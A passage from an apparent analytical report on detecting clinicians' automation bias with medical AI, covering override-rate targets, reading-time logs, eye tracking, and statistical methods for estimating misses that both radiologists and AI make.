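Patients who return for another scan are unusual, since physicians tend to order one when symptoms persist or the first result was doubtful. The second reading is also not independent, because it involves the same AI and a radiologist who may have seen the first report. Having experts review the original images avoids most of these problems.

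### When agreement becomes a target

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, used an agreement measure to manage its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's software, AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes to a language model at several points in a visit. The model, GPT-4o at the time, rates the notes green, yellow or red. A red rating opens a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing with the decision changed or unchanged. If the clinician changes the notes, the model rates them again.

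Penda's managers tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the model's last rating was red for at least one category, such as diagnosis or treatment. This share is roughly an override rate for the most serious warnings, although it also includes warnings the clinician never read.

Penda had the kind of baseline that the pulmonary embolism study lacked. It randomly assigned half the clinicians at each clinic to use AI Consult and ran the software silently for the others. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the warnings had little effect. Managers then began coaching clinicians and sent each one their own rate and their decile among peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

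The campaign may well have improved care. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In visits during the campaign, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. In the month before the campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% and not statistically significant. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

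The benefit to patients is less certain. In a later randomized trial with more than 9,600 patients, notes and recommendations were better with the tool, but short-term outcomes did not change significantly, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it.

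The left-in-red rate is a seriously flawed target because clinicians can lower it by giving in to wrong warnings. The reviewing physicians found a clinically meaningful error in 46% of the visits left in red for diagnosis. In the other 54%, the clinician was apparently right to let the diagnosis stand. For diagnostic tests, errors were about equally common whether the final rating was red (29%), yellow (33%) or green (31%), so there is little reason to think that clearing a red rating in this category improved care. These figures are rough because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error.

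One clinician complained that the tool gave red ratings for injections even when the notes showed that the patient could not keep medication down. Switching such a patient to tablets would have improved the clinician's ranking but made the treatment worse.

Clinicians may also be able to clear a warning by rewriting the notes without changing the care. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which may simply have been better. But the reduction in treatment errors appeared to be 21.5% when GPT-4.1 reviewed the visits, compared with 13% when physicians did. The researchers mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it, as a possible reason. Here, clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

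By the end of the study, the rate of unresolved warnings for clinicians at the 10th percentile had fallen from 20% to 0%. Penda ranked these clinicians among its best performers, and perhaps they were. But some of the warnings were wrong, so a clinician who never leaves one unresolved may be deferring to the AI. A hospital that monitors automation bias should check whether this is happening.

A safer target would reward clinicians both for rejecting wrong warnings and for acting on correct ones. To calculate it, reviewers would have to judge a random sample of warnings, including those that clinicians followed. If that is too expensive, the hospital can still use the raw override rate to find warnings that nobody reads, but should not use it to rank clinicians.

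## Viewing time: what logs and eye tracking can show

A radiologist who searches a scan thoroughly and finds nothing files the same report as one who sees the AI's grey mark, glances at the images and signs. Agreement rates don't distinguish the two, but viewing time might. Hospital software already stores many timestamps, and researchers use several of the intervals between them as reading times, though few of these intervals measure how long anyone looked at the images.

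| Measure | What it covers | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Order to diagnosis | From the request for a scan to the diagnosis | Consists mostly of waiting |
| Turnaround time | From the end of the scan to the first report | Depends on the scan's place in the queue |
| Open to signed | From opening the case to signing the report | Includes phone calls, breaks and work on other cases |
| Active viewing | Periods in which the software registers scrolling, clicks or typing | Leaves out time spent studying a still image |
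| Time on the AI's output | Periods in which the output is open or the pointer rests on it | The physician may be looking elsewhere |
| Gaze | Where on the screen the eyes rest, and for how long | A physician can look at a lesion without recognizing it |

### Times that mostly measure waiting

In the pulmonary embolism study, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the mean time from order to diagnosis rose from 3.57 hours before rollout to 3.72 hours afterward. For scans where the radiologist diagnosed a clot, it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. They call this interval reading time and consider the second increase consistent with a longer review of flagged scans. But the median radiologist signed the report about 9 minutes after the AI's alert, so most of those hours must have passed before anyone read the scan. Cutting a reading from ten minutes to five would shorten the interval by only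 about 2%.

Turnaround time starts later but still includes time spent in the queue. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chicago hospital where an AI moved scans with suspected lung clots to the front of the queue. During working hours, the mean turnaround time for scans with a clot fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7. On nights and weekends, when scans arrived less often, it fell by 2.8 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

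The researchers also simulated the queue, assuming that radiologists read no faster with the AI than without it. The simulation predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, fairly close to what they observed. The reordered queue can therefore explain the shorter turnaround, even if radiologists looked just as carefully as before.

These timestamps were also unreliable. Staff entered the end of each scan by hand, and for 5,327 of 16,579 scans the time they entered was later than the time of the report. The researchers excluded those scans, but smaller errors would have gone unnoticed.

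### Interruptions, parallel cases and idle screens

The time from opening a case to closing it is a closer measure of viewing time. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* took this interval from the image archive's log and excluded readings longer than 120 seconds because an interruption might have lengthened them. This limit is sensible, but it also removes uninterrupted readings that took more than two minutes, possibly including those where the radiologist struggled with the AI's output. A hospital should use the same limit before and after rollout, report how many readings it removes, and check whether a different limit changes the result.

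Some archives log only when a radiologist closes a case. Thompson and colleagues had such an archive, so they used the time between one closure and the next as the reading time. They did this only for residents, who read one case after another, because senior radiologists do other work between cases. They also excluded gaps of more than an hour and days on which a resident read fewer than 30 cases. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans of the colon, used the time between signed reports, so it had no reading time for the first report of each day.

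With either method, a 20-minute coffee break counts as part of a reading. If a radiologist reads five scans and then signs all five reports together, the first appears to have taken all the time and the other four a few seconds each, which would make those four readings look careless.

It can be hard to tell when an interruption begins, even with a camera. In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, researchers telephoned radiologists during a case and asked them to look at a different one. Several kept examining the first case while they listened to the message.

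Health-record vendors try to exclude idle time by counting only active use. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) found that studies based on records from Epic, a large vendor, stopped counting time as active after 5 seconds without activity. Another vendor, Cerner, counts a minute as active if it contains enough typing, clicks or mouse movement. According to a 2022 correction to the review, Cerner also counts periods in which logged events are less than 45 seconds apart. Of the 58 articles that measured active use, 24 did not explain how they defined it.

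These rules suit physicians who write notes, but a radiologist who studies one image for ten seconds without touching the mouse would count as idle under the 5-second limit. The hospital also needs to know if the vendor changes the limit, because that could look like a change in physicians' behavior.

The best protection is to time some readings directly and compare the results with the log. Sexauer and Bestler (2022), in *Time Is Money*, used timestamps to calculate dictation times for more than 100,000 examinations and had two radiologists time another 329 for comparison. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logs with direct observation of 101 clinic visits. The median difference was less than half a minute for check-in and for staff logging in and out. That is accurate enough for timing a clinic visit but not for timing the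 reading of a screening mammogram, which a radiologist can finish in half a minute.

### Reading times in German breast screening

PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's breast-screening program, measured times this short. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analyzed examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose between the usual software and a viewer with AI.

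The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they opened the images. For the most suspicious examinations, the radiologist first read the images without help, and if they found nothing suspicious, the AI alerted them and showed them where to look again. The AI left the remaining examinations unclassified.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for safety-net cases. Radiologists would probably have read the examinations tagged normal faster even without the tag, so the shorter times don't show that the tag makes them hurry. They found cancer in only 1.7 of every 10,000 examinations tagged normal, compared with 62 of every 10,000 overall. The viewer also had a separate tab that presented the examinations tagged normal one after another for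 fast reading. Safety-net cases took longer partly because an alert prompts a second look.

To isolate the effect of the tag, the researchers would have needed reading times for similar examinations read without the AI. The AI had silently classified the examinations in the control group, so they could identify similar ones, but for technical reasons they could not measure reading times there. The data therefore cannot show that the AI caused any of the difference. Before rollout, a hospital should check that its existing viewer records the times it will want to compare.

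The detection figures give a rough check on whether radiologists became careless with tagged examinations. When at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, 5.2% of these examinations went to a consensus conference, compared with 5.1% when neither did. This suggests that radiologists using the viewer were still looking for signs of cancer. But they found only 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations with the viewer (20 in 154,891), compared with 2.3 per 10,000 without it (25 in 107,164).

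That gap is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of automation bias. With only 45 cancers in total, chance could explain much of it, and the radiologists' choice of software could explain some. The AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once, so some radiologists switched to their usual software for examinations without the normal tag. A radiologist who noticed something odd in an examination tagged normal had the same reason to switch, which could have moved a cancer into the control group.

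Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may use automation bias for a good purpose, by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The same bias could lead radiologists to dismiss a cancer that the AI has tagged as normal. The researchers had not yet identified cancers that both radiologists missed, but they plan to look for them in a follow-up after two to three years.

### What eye tracking adds

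An eye tracker shows where a radiologist looks during those 16 or 30 seconds. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a typical device, which shines infrared light on the eyes and uses a camera to calculate where on the screen they point. Researchers count fixations, which are brief pauses of the eyes on one spot.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment with ten British breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years of experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with AI six weeks later. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and they made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it.

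This change in gaze is very small for such a large loss in detection. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing. The difference over that time is less than one fixation, which no hospital log would show.

The readers' fixations also became slightly shorter, but published accounts differ on the details. The researchers' abstract gives 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without it, in cases where the AI raised a false alarm. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) gives 54 and 56 seconds, which cannot be right because the median for a whole reading was only 25 to 34 seconds. AuntMinnie uses the correct unit but reports the change for cancers that the AI missed. The abstract is probably right, since Hall quotes the researchers describing "a quicker,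 more superficial review" of false alarms.

A quicker look can accompany a better decision, as it did on those false alarms. The readers' median specificity was 21% without AI and 39% with it, although the AI had marked something in every one of these healthy women. The suspicion scores beside the marks may explain the improvement, since a low score could reassure a reader. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram with three AI marks, none scoring above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

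All the readers worked without AI first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the cases again. But familiarity would normally help readers, so it is unlikely to explain the missed cancers. The readers also had little experience with AI, and wrong outputs were unusually common, as in the experiments with planted errors.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists searched more narrowly and were more accurate overall.

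| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Accuracy (area under the curve) | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen examination with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. All the differences in the table were statistically significant except the one in reading time.

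The two experiments are compatible. Gommers and colleagues averaged over all the cases, and when an AI usually marks the right spot, it is efficient to spend more time there and less elsewhere. Taib and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, and such a narrow search is dangerous when the cancer lies outside the marked area.

A department's average reading time can also stay the same when its radiologists spend much less time on unflagged images, if they spend more on flagged ones. Gommers told RSNA that low AI scores seemed to help radiologists move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look.

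Eye tracking can also help show whether a reader who missed a lesion never looked at it, or looked at it and then failed to recognize it or dismissed it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* counts how often the eyes move between the AI's output and the original image, which comes closer to measuring whether someone checks the AI than total viewing time does. Running an occasional study with volunteers is more practical than installing eye trackers at every workstation.

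### Hovering over the AI's output

A hospital without eye trackers may be able to track the mouse pointer instead. In the pulmonary embolism study, the vendor logged whether radiologists hovered over the image in which the AI had marked a clot. Because the log recorded every hover as one minute long, the researchers could count hovers but not measure how long anyone looked. They divided the radiologists into four groups by how often each one hovered.

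| Group | Share of flags hovered over | Agreement with the AI's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8.3% | 80.9% |
| Second quarter | 17.8% | 87.7% |
| Third quarter | 26.3% | 90.9% |
| Highest quarter | 44.5% | 80.8% |

Agreement was highest among radiologists who hovered moderately often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who seldom hovered relied on their own judgment, while those who hovered most examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to disagree. This is plausible, but a radiologist can study the marked region in the scan without hovering over the AI's preview. As with the other agreement rates, the moderate group could contain either the best radiologists or the most over-reliant ones.

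Hover logs also don't help detect errors of omission. When the AI flags nothing, there is no marked image to hover over, so the log can't show whether a radiologist relied on the absence of a flag.

Nearly all alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so the time from opening to signing includes time both before and after the alert. A hospital should use the timestamps to divide the reading at the moment the alert appears. The median radiologist began a draft as soon as the scan was open and responded to the alert 4 minutes after it arrived. If the software keeps earlier versions of the draft, the text written before the alert may show what the radiologist thought at that point, unless it contains only the standard template.

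These data also show how a few very long intervals can distort an average. On flagged scans, the average time to the final report was 30.1 minutes when radiologists hovered and 52.1 minutes when they did not, so hovering appears to save a lot of time. But the medians differed by only about a minute, at 17.0 and 18.2 minutes.

### Testing whether faster reading leads to misses

Viewing times can fall for reasons other than automation bias. If an AI reliably recognizes normal scans, radiologists can reasonably spend less time on them and more on difficult ones. They may also read faster because they have become used to the software or have a better dictation system. To detect automation bias, a hospital needs to check whether radiologists spend less time on the cases where the AI is wrong, and whether they then miss the disease.

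A department can begin with a regression model of viewing time:

log(viewing time) = reader + case difficulty + *a* × unflagged + *b* × after rollout + *c* × (unflagged and after rollout)

Terms written as words, such as "unflagged", equal 1 if they apply to the scan and 0 if they do not. The logarithm reduces the influence of very long readings and turns the results into percentage changes. The coefficient *b* is the change on flagged scans after rollout, and *c* is the additional change on unflagged scans. If a new dictation system speeds up all readings by the same percentage, it affects *b* but not *c*.

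The reader term compares each radiologist with their own earlier readings. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study in which three radiologists read chest X-rays, shows why this is necessary. According to figures in its 2025 preprint, one radiologist followed the AI on 67% of its false alarms and the other two on only 8%. That radiologist was also by far the fastest, at about 5 seconds per X-ray with the AI, but took only about 4 seconds without it, so the AI had not caused the speed. If someone like this joined a department after rollout, a model without the reader term would show a general drop in viewing time.

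Estimates of case difficulty should use facts that do not depend on the reading, such as the number of images, their quality and whether the patient came from the emergency department. In the pulmonary embolism study, the share of emergency scans rose from 56% to 75% after rollout, which could have changed viewing times by itself.

Suppose that two departments each read 10,000 scans in the year before rollout and 10,000 in the year after. In each year the AI misses 100 clots, and both departments know from silent running which ones it would have missed in the first year. Their typical viewing times, adjusted for reader and difficulty, are the same:

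| | Before rollout | After rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans, both departments | 300 s | 270 s |
| Unflagged scans, both departments | 240 s | 162 s |
| Clots missed by the AI that department A finds | 70 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Clots missed by the AI that department B finds | 70 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

Viewing time on flagged scans fell by 10%, so *b* is log(0.9), or about −0.11. If unflagged scans had followed the same trend, they would have taken 216 seconds. They took 162, which is 25% less, so *c* is log(0.75), or about −0.29. The model gives the same result for both departments, but only department B has a problem. Department A has saved time while missing almost no additional clots.

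The department should then look at viewing times for the clots that the AI missed, allowing for the extra time a scan takes when the radiologist finds a clot and has to measure it, describe it and perhaps telephone the treating physician. Department B finds fewer of these clots than before, so its average viewing time for them would fall even if its radiologists searched as carefully as ever. For a similar reason, the colon study calculated reading times separately for scans on which the radiologist reported no polyp. Department B can likewise compare viewing times for the 30 clots that its radiologists missed before rollout and the 55 they missed afterward. If the time spent on these scans also fell by about a third, the radiologists searched them less before reporting them as clear.

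Comparing radiologists can strengthen the case that hurried reading caused the misses. Suppose the half of department B's radiologists who sped up most on unflagged scans found 35 of 50 such clots before rollout and 15 of 50 afterward, while the other half went from 35 to 30. This difference would support that explanation. If both halves had declined equally, department B would have to look for another one.

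Automation bias can occur even when viewing time is stable. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers missed many more cancers although their eye movements hardly changed. Viewing time is therefore most useful for explaining a drop in detection that the department has already found.

Neither of the two large deployments had the data for this test. PRAIM lacked reading times without the AI, and the pulmonary embolism study lacked a baseline from silent running. A hospital with both kinds of data still needs to know about the 55 clots that department B and its AI both missed, and none of the radiology reports mention them.

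## Finding the misses that nobody reported

The 55 clots that department B and its AI both missed are hard to find because nothing in the patients' records draws attention to them. When the AI and the report both indicate a disease, the patient is treated, and later tests may expose a mistake. When only one of them does, someone has a reason to check which was right. When neither does, the patient usually goes home and nobody looks at the scan again. Every shared miss is in this last group, which is also by far the largest.

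A hospital's error rates therefore depend on which cases it checks. Verification bias arises when a test's result influences whether anyone checks it against the reference standard. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer screening program. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

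Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cancers found among them suggest that the scan probably missed about 50 in total. A quarter of the people with abnormal scans also had no biopsy, and the same correction raises the number of detected cancers from 50 to about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

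### What a review of disagreements finds

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes an early review workflow in a health system where an AI checked urgent CT scans for bleeding in the skull, neck fractures and lung clots. Software emailed the quality team when the AI rated a finding as highly probable, the report was negative, and the radiologist had not opened the AI's output. Over two and a half years, the software selected 46 of 111,674 scans, and a second review confirmed 26 missed diagnoses. Staff corrected the report within 24 hours in 85% of these cases.

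The workflow helped those patients and took little effort, since reviewers had to read only 46 scans. But 26 in 111,674, or 0.02%, is not the radiologists' miss rate, because the workflow was designed to look for misses only among the 12,412 scans that the AI had flagged. It cannot find abnormalities that the AI missed, and it also leaves out flags that a radiologist opened and wrongly dismissed.

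*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a review at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York. Northwell's researchers compared AI outputs with radiologists' reports for 32,501 CT scans for pulmonary embolism. The two matched in 97.8% of cases. Chest radiologists reviewed the rest and agreed with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them, including 85.6% of the cases where only the AI reported a clot and 89.8% of those where only the radiologist did.

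These percentages are less certain than they look. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports preliminary figures presented in 2024 for the same number of scans, in which the radiologist was right in only 77% of disagreements. Whatever the reason for the change, a hospital should not treat the first result of an expert review as final.

A bigger problem is that the review of disagreements did not cover the roughly 29,000 scans that the radiologist and the AI both called negative. Iversen quotes one of the researchers as saying that radiologists who saw the AI's output had a sensitivity of 99.2%. The published rates imply that these radiologists missed about 25 clots that the AI flagged, out of about 3,000 confirmed clots. Those misses alone give a sensitivity of 99.2%, so the figure seems to have been calculated as if the radiologist and the AI never missed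 the same clot. If one in 1,000 of the scans that both called negative contained a clot, the radiologists would have missed more than twice as many clots as the review found, and their sensitivity would be about 98%. At one in 200, it would be about 95%.

A review of disagreements between radiologists and the AI can make automation bias look like an improvement in the AI. Suppose the AI in department B flags 900 clots a year and misses 100, so its sensitivity is 90%. Before rollout, radiologists find 70 of those 100, and the AI appears to have detected 900 of 970 known clots, or 93%. After rollout, they find only 45, and the AI's apparent sensitivity rises to 900 of 945, or 95%. The review shows fewer disagreements and a higher sensitivity because the radiologists are catching fewer of the AI's misses.

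### Why the disagreements cannot predict the shared misses

It is tempting to calculate the number of shared misses from the other groups. If the physician and the AI made their errors independently, the number would be:

shared misses = (cases found only by the physician × cases found only by the AI) ÷ cases found by both

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) provides data to test this formula. It analyzed 3,902 head scans from an emergency hospital in Stockholm. An on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had read each scan, and a second radiologist had reviewed it within a few days. The researchers later ran three AI products on the scans to look for bleeding.

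The first radiologist and the best of the three products found the same 142 bleeds. The radiologist found another 10 that the AI missed, and the AI found 17 that the radiologist missed. The formula predicts about one shared miss, but there were at least seven, known only because the second radiologist or another AI found them. Small bleeds are probably hard for both people and software to detect. The hospital was not using any of these products, so automation bias did not affect this result. Where physicians do rely on the AI, the formula should underestimate shared misses even more.

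Seven shared misses in about 3,700 double-negative scans is a rate of roughly two per 1,000. The true rate could be higher, because Järlevi and colleagues did not further review the 3,517 scans that all five readers, human and AI, called negative. They counted these scans as free of bleeding but acknowledge that some may contain subtle bleeds.

### Four ways to search the double-negative cases

| Method | Delay | Main cost | Blind spot |
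|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | Days to weeks | Expert time, spent mostly on normal scans | Disease that the reviewers also overlook |
| Follow-up records | Weeks for repeat scans, years for cancers found between screening rounds | Linking records and re-reading old images | Patients who recover, die or go elsewhere without a diagnosis |
| Second algorithm | Minutes once it is running | A license or training data, and review of its false alarms | Disease that both algorithms miss |
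| Offline test set | None once the set exists | Building the set and keeping it current | Misses in current patients, and ambiguous cases if the set excludes them |

A British teleradiology company already audits a random sample of its scans. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit in which 30 experienced radiologists reviewed 1,416 head scans from a pool of 27,432. After duplicates were removed, the sample included 1,150 scans on which the AI had reported no bleeding. The radiologists found bleeding on 16 of these.

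The auditors compared their findings with the original reports, but the published study omits that comparison, so readers can't tell how many of the 16 bleeds the original radiologist had also missed. A hospital that runs such an audit should make this comparison the main result, because it separates the AI misses that a physician caught from those the physician also missed.

The drawback is expert time, since 500 scans at ten minutes each would take each reviewer about 83 hours. A hospital can instead review every scan from a short period, as the University Hospital of Salzburg did. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that two specialists there jointly reviewed 46 scans from one period and 40 from another six months later. Reviewing every scan avoids verification bias, but 86 scans are far too few to measure something that may happen twice in 1,000.

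In cancer screening, the classic way to find misses in follow-up records is to look for cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. If a woman has a normal mammogram and is diagnosed with breast cancer before her next one, experts can check whether the tumor was already visible on the earlier images. This takes less reading time than random review because every case involves a real cancer. But follow-up is slow. By the time the German screening study has its follow-up data, two or three years later, the sites may be using a different version of the AI.

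For acute conditions, the wait is shorter but the records are less complete. Fewer than 4% of the patients in the pulmonary embolism study had another scan within 30 days. A patient with a missed clot may also recover without treatment, go to a different hospital or die without an autopsy. Follow-up records therefore give only a minimum number of misses, and a case counts toward that number only after someone has confirmed that the disease was visible on the first scan.

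The hospital has to search the follow-up records of patients with negative reports. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* compared the four months before an AI was introduced with the four months after. It searched radiology reports for words such as "embolus" and collected follow-up data for the confirmed cases. This is a sensible way to count reported clots, but it cannot find clots that no report mentions.

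A second algorithm can search every double-negative scan, which no hospital could afford to have experts do. In the Swedish study, the three AI products together found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed. The best product found six of them, and the others found two and three.

Stanford researchers have built an "ensembled monitoring model" that compares a commercial AI's results with those of five other models (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). The five were trained separately to detect bleeding on head scans. Each analyzes the same scan as the commercial product and answers yes or no, and the share that agree with the product indicates how far to trust its result. The method needs no access to the product's inner workings, which vendors rarely provide. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the system, *Operationalizing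 Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), presents it as an alternative to slow manual reviews of small samples.

Fang and colleagues tested the system on 2,919 scans, 1,315 of which showed bleeding. The commercial AI missed 532 of the bleeds. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 415 of these, but all five also missed the other 117 (22% of the misses). The shared mistakes typically involved very subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. A radiologist may well miss the same subtle bleeds, so the system probably works worst on the cases a hospital most needs to find.

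False alarms are also a problem. If 5% of scans showed bleeding and the models behaved as they did in the test, at least one model would contradict the negative result on about 430 of every 1,000 scans. Only about 16 of those 430 would contain a bleed, and the physician would already have reported some of these. Fang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which radiologists look more closely at a negative result only if all five models contradict it. Even then, at a prevalence of 5%, the rule led to unnecessary reviews in 1.4% of cases and raised accuracy by only about 0.4%.

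The Stanford system is meant to inform radiologists while they read. A hospital that uses it to look for shared misses should hide its output until the report is signed. Otherwise physicians might come to rely on the monitor too. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong result could give physicians false confidence.

A hospital can also build an offline test set of past scans with well-established diagnoses and run the AI on it whenever the software changes. Because the diagnoses are known, staff can immediately see every finding the AI misses. If physicians read the same scans, staff can also see which findings both the physicians and the AI miss. The diagnoses must come from better evidence than the original reports, or scans with findings that both missed in the past will be labeled normal.

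Test sets tend to differ from everyday practice. About 45% of the scans in the Stanford test set showed bleeding, compared with 16.7% in a recent sample of the hospital's own patients. The choice of cases can also make the set too easy. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, two additional senior radiologists reviewed every scan, which is a stronger check than most studies make. The researchers then excluded scans on which the experts could not confidently agree. This makes the test of the software cleaner but probably removes many of the scans that a physician and an AI would both get wrong.

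Of these methods, only random review gives an unbiased estimate of how many misses current patients have suffered, though it covers only the misses that experts can see. A hospital with a small budget should start with random review. It can use a second algorithm to decide where to look more closely, and follow-up records to catch what its reviewers overlook.

### Keeping the reviewers blind

Reviewers who know what the AI and the first physician concluded are vulnerable to the same bias the hospital is trying to measure. The auditors in the British study looked at each scan first, but saw the original report and the AI's output before recording their rating. Pettet and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results.

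The hospital should therefore give reviewers the images and the clinical question, without the report, the AI's marks or any sign of the scan's place in the queue. If reviewers know that every scan in the batch is double-negative, they will expect to find nothing, so a coordinator can mix in scans with confirmed disease. These scans also provide a rough check on the reviewers' accuracy, although confirmed clots are usually easier to see than missed ones.

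If a reviewer wrongly reports a clot on 1% of normal scans, a sample of 500 will produce about five apparent misses that are not real, perhaps more than the real ones. A second reviewer should read each suspected miss along with some normal scans, without knowing which is which. The team should consult later scans and other records to settle the diagnosis only after both reviewers have recorded their opinions. If the patient may still be at risk, the team should contact the treating physician immediately and finish the blinded review afterward.

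### Estimating the total from a sample

Suppose a department reads 10,000 scans in a year, and on 8,900 of them neither the AI nor the report indicates a clot. Reviewers examine 500 of these 8,900, chosen at random, and find two missed clots. The best estimate for the whole group is:

2 ÷ 500 × 8,900 ≈ 36 shared misses

The sample contained only two misses, so chance has a large influence on this estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 128.

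Suppose physicians found 60 clots that the AI had missed. If the department reviewed only disagreements, they would appear to have caught all of the AI's misses, because the review would leave out clots that both missed. With an estimated 36 shared misses, they caught 60 of 96, or 63%. But the interval for shared misses runs from 4 to 128, so the true rate could be anywhere from 94% (60 of 64) to 32% (60 of 188). The department needs a larger sample to tell whether its radiologists are excellent at catching the AI's misses or it has a serious problem with automation bias.

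Finding no misses in a sample would not prove that there were none. When a check finds no misses, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% interval for the miss rate at about 3 divided by the number of cases checked. *Who labels best?*, a study of software that extracts data from radiology reports, found no software errors in 400 randomly chosen entries and put the upper limit at 0.75%. For 500 scans without a miss, the limit is 0.6%, which allows for up to 53 missed clots among the 8,900.

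The department can find more misses with the same effort if it reviews suspicious scans more often than others. It then has to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the simple sample, each scan had a chance of 500 in 8,900, so each one reviewed represents 17.8 scans. Now suppose that a second algorithm disputes 900 of the double-negative results, and reviewers examine 300 of those and 200 of the other 8,000:

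| Group | Scans | Reviewed | Weight | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second algorithm | 900 | 300 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Not disputed | 8,000 | 200 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 8,900 | 500 | | 7 | 58 |

Without the weights, seven misses in 500 scans would suggest about 125 in the whole group, more than twice the weighted estimate. The unweighted figure is too high because reviewers deliberately looked where misses were more common.

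Medical researchers have used this approach for other tests. In *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study of cervical screening in India, women with negative results had a full examination only if the researchers randomly selected them. The researchers sorted all 2,331 women into eight groups, one for each combination of results on three tests, and weighted the women who had biopsy results to represent everyone in their group. A hospital can do the same with the four combinations of AI output and report. If it reviews every disagreement, each of those cases gets a weight of 1.

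Weighting removes the bias but leaves the estimate uncertain. In the example, one clot in the undisputed group accounts for 40 of the 58 estimated misses. If the reviewers had not selected that scan, the estimate would have been 18. Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in their screening example, where finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. The department should therefore not spend nearly all its effort on the suspicious scans, even though it finds more misses there.

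The weights are also valid only if the department knows each scan's chance of selection. For misses found through a complaint or a colleague's remark, the chance of selection is unknown. The department should count each of these once and keep them out of the random sample, because multiplying such a case by 17.8 would count misses that never happened.

Even an accurate count of shared misses does not show how many the AI caused, because physicians would have missed some of those clots without it.

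## Comparing error rates before and after rollout

To estimate how many misses the AI caused or prevented, a hospital has to compare its physicians' error rates with what they would have been without the AI. Nobody can observe those second rates after rollout, so every study design uses a substitute. The table lists five designs, from weakest to strongest.

| Design | Comparison | Assumption | Example of an event that breaks it |
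|---|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after | One site's error rate before and after rollout | Nothing else that affects errors changed | Staff begin to record errors more thoroughly, or referrals change |
| Interrupted time series | The error rate after rollout and the continuation of the earlier trend | The trend would have continued | A new scanner arrives in the month of rollout |
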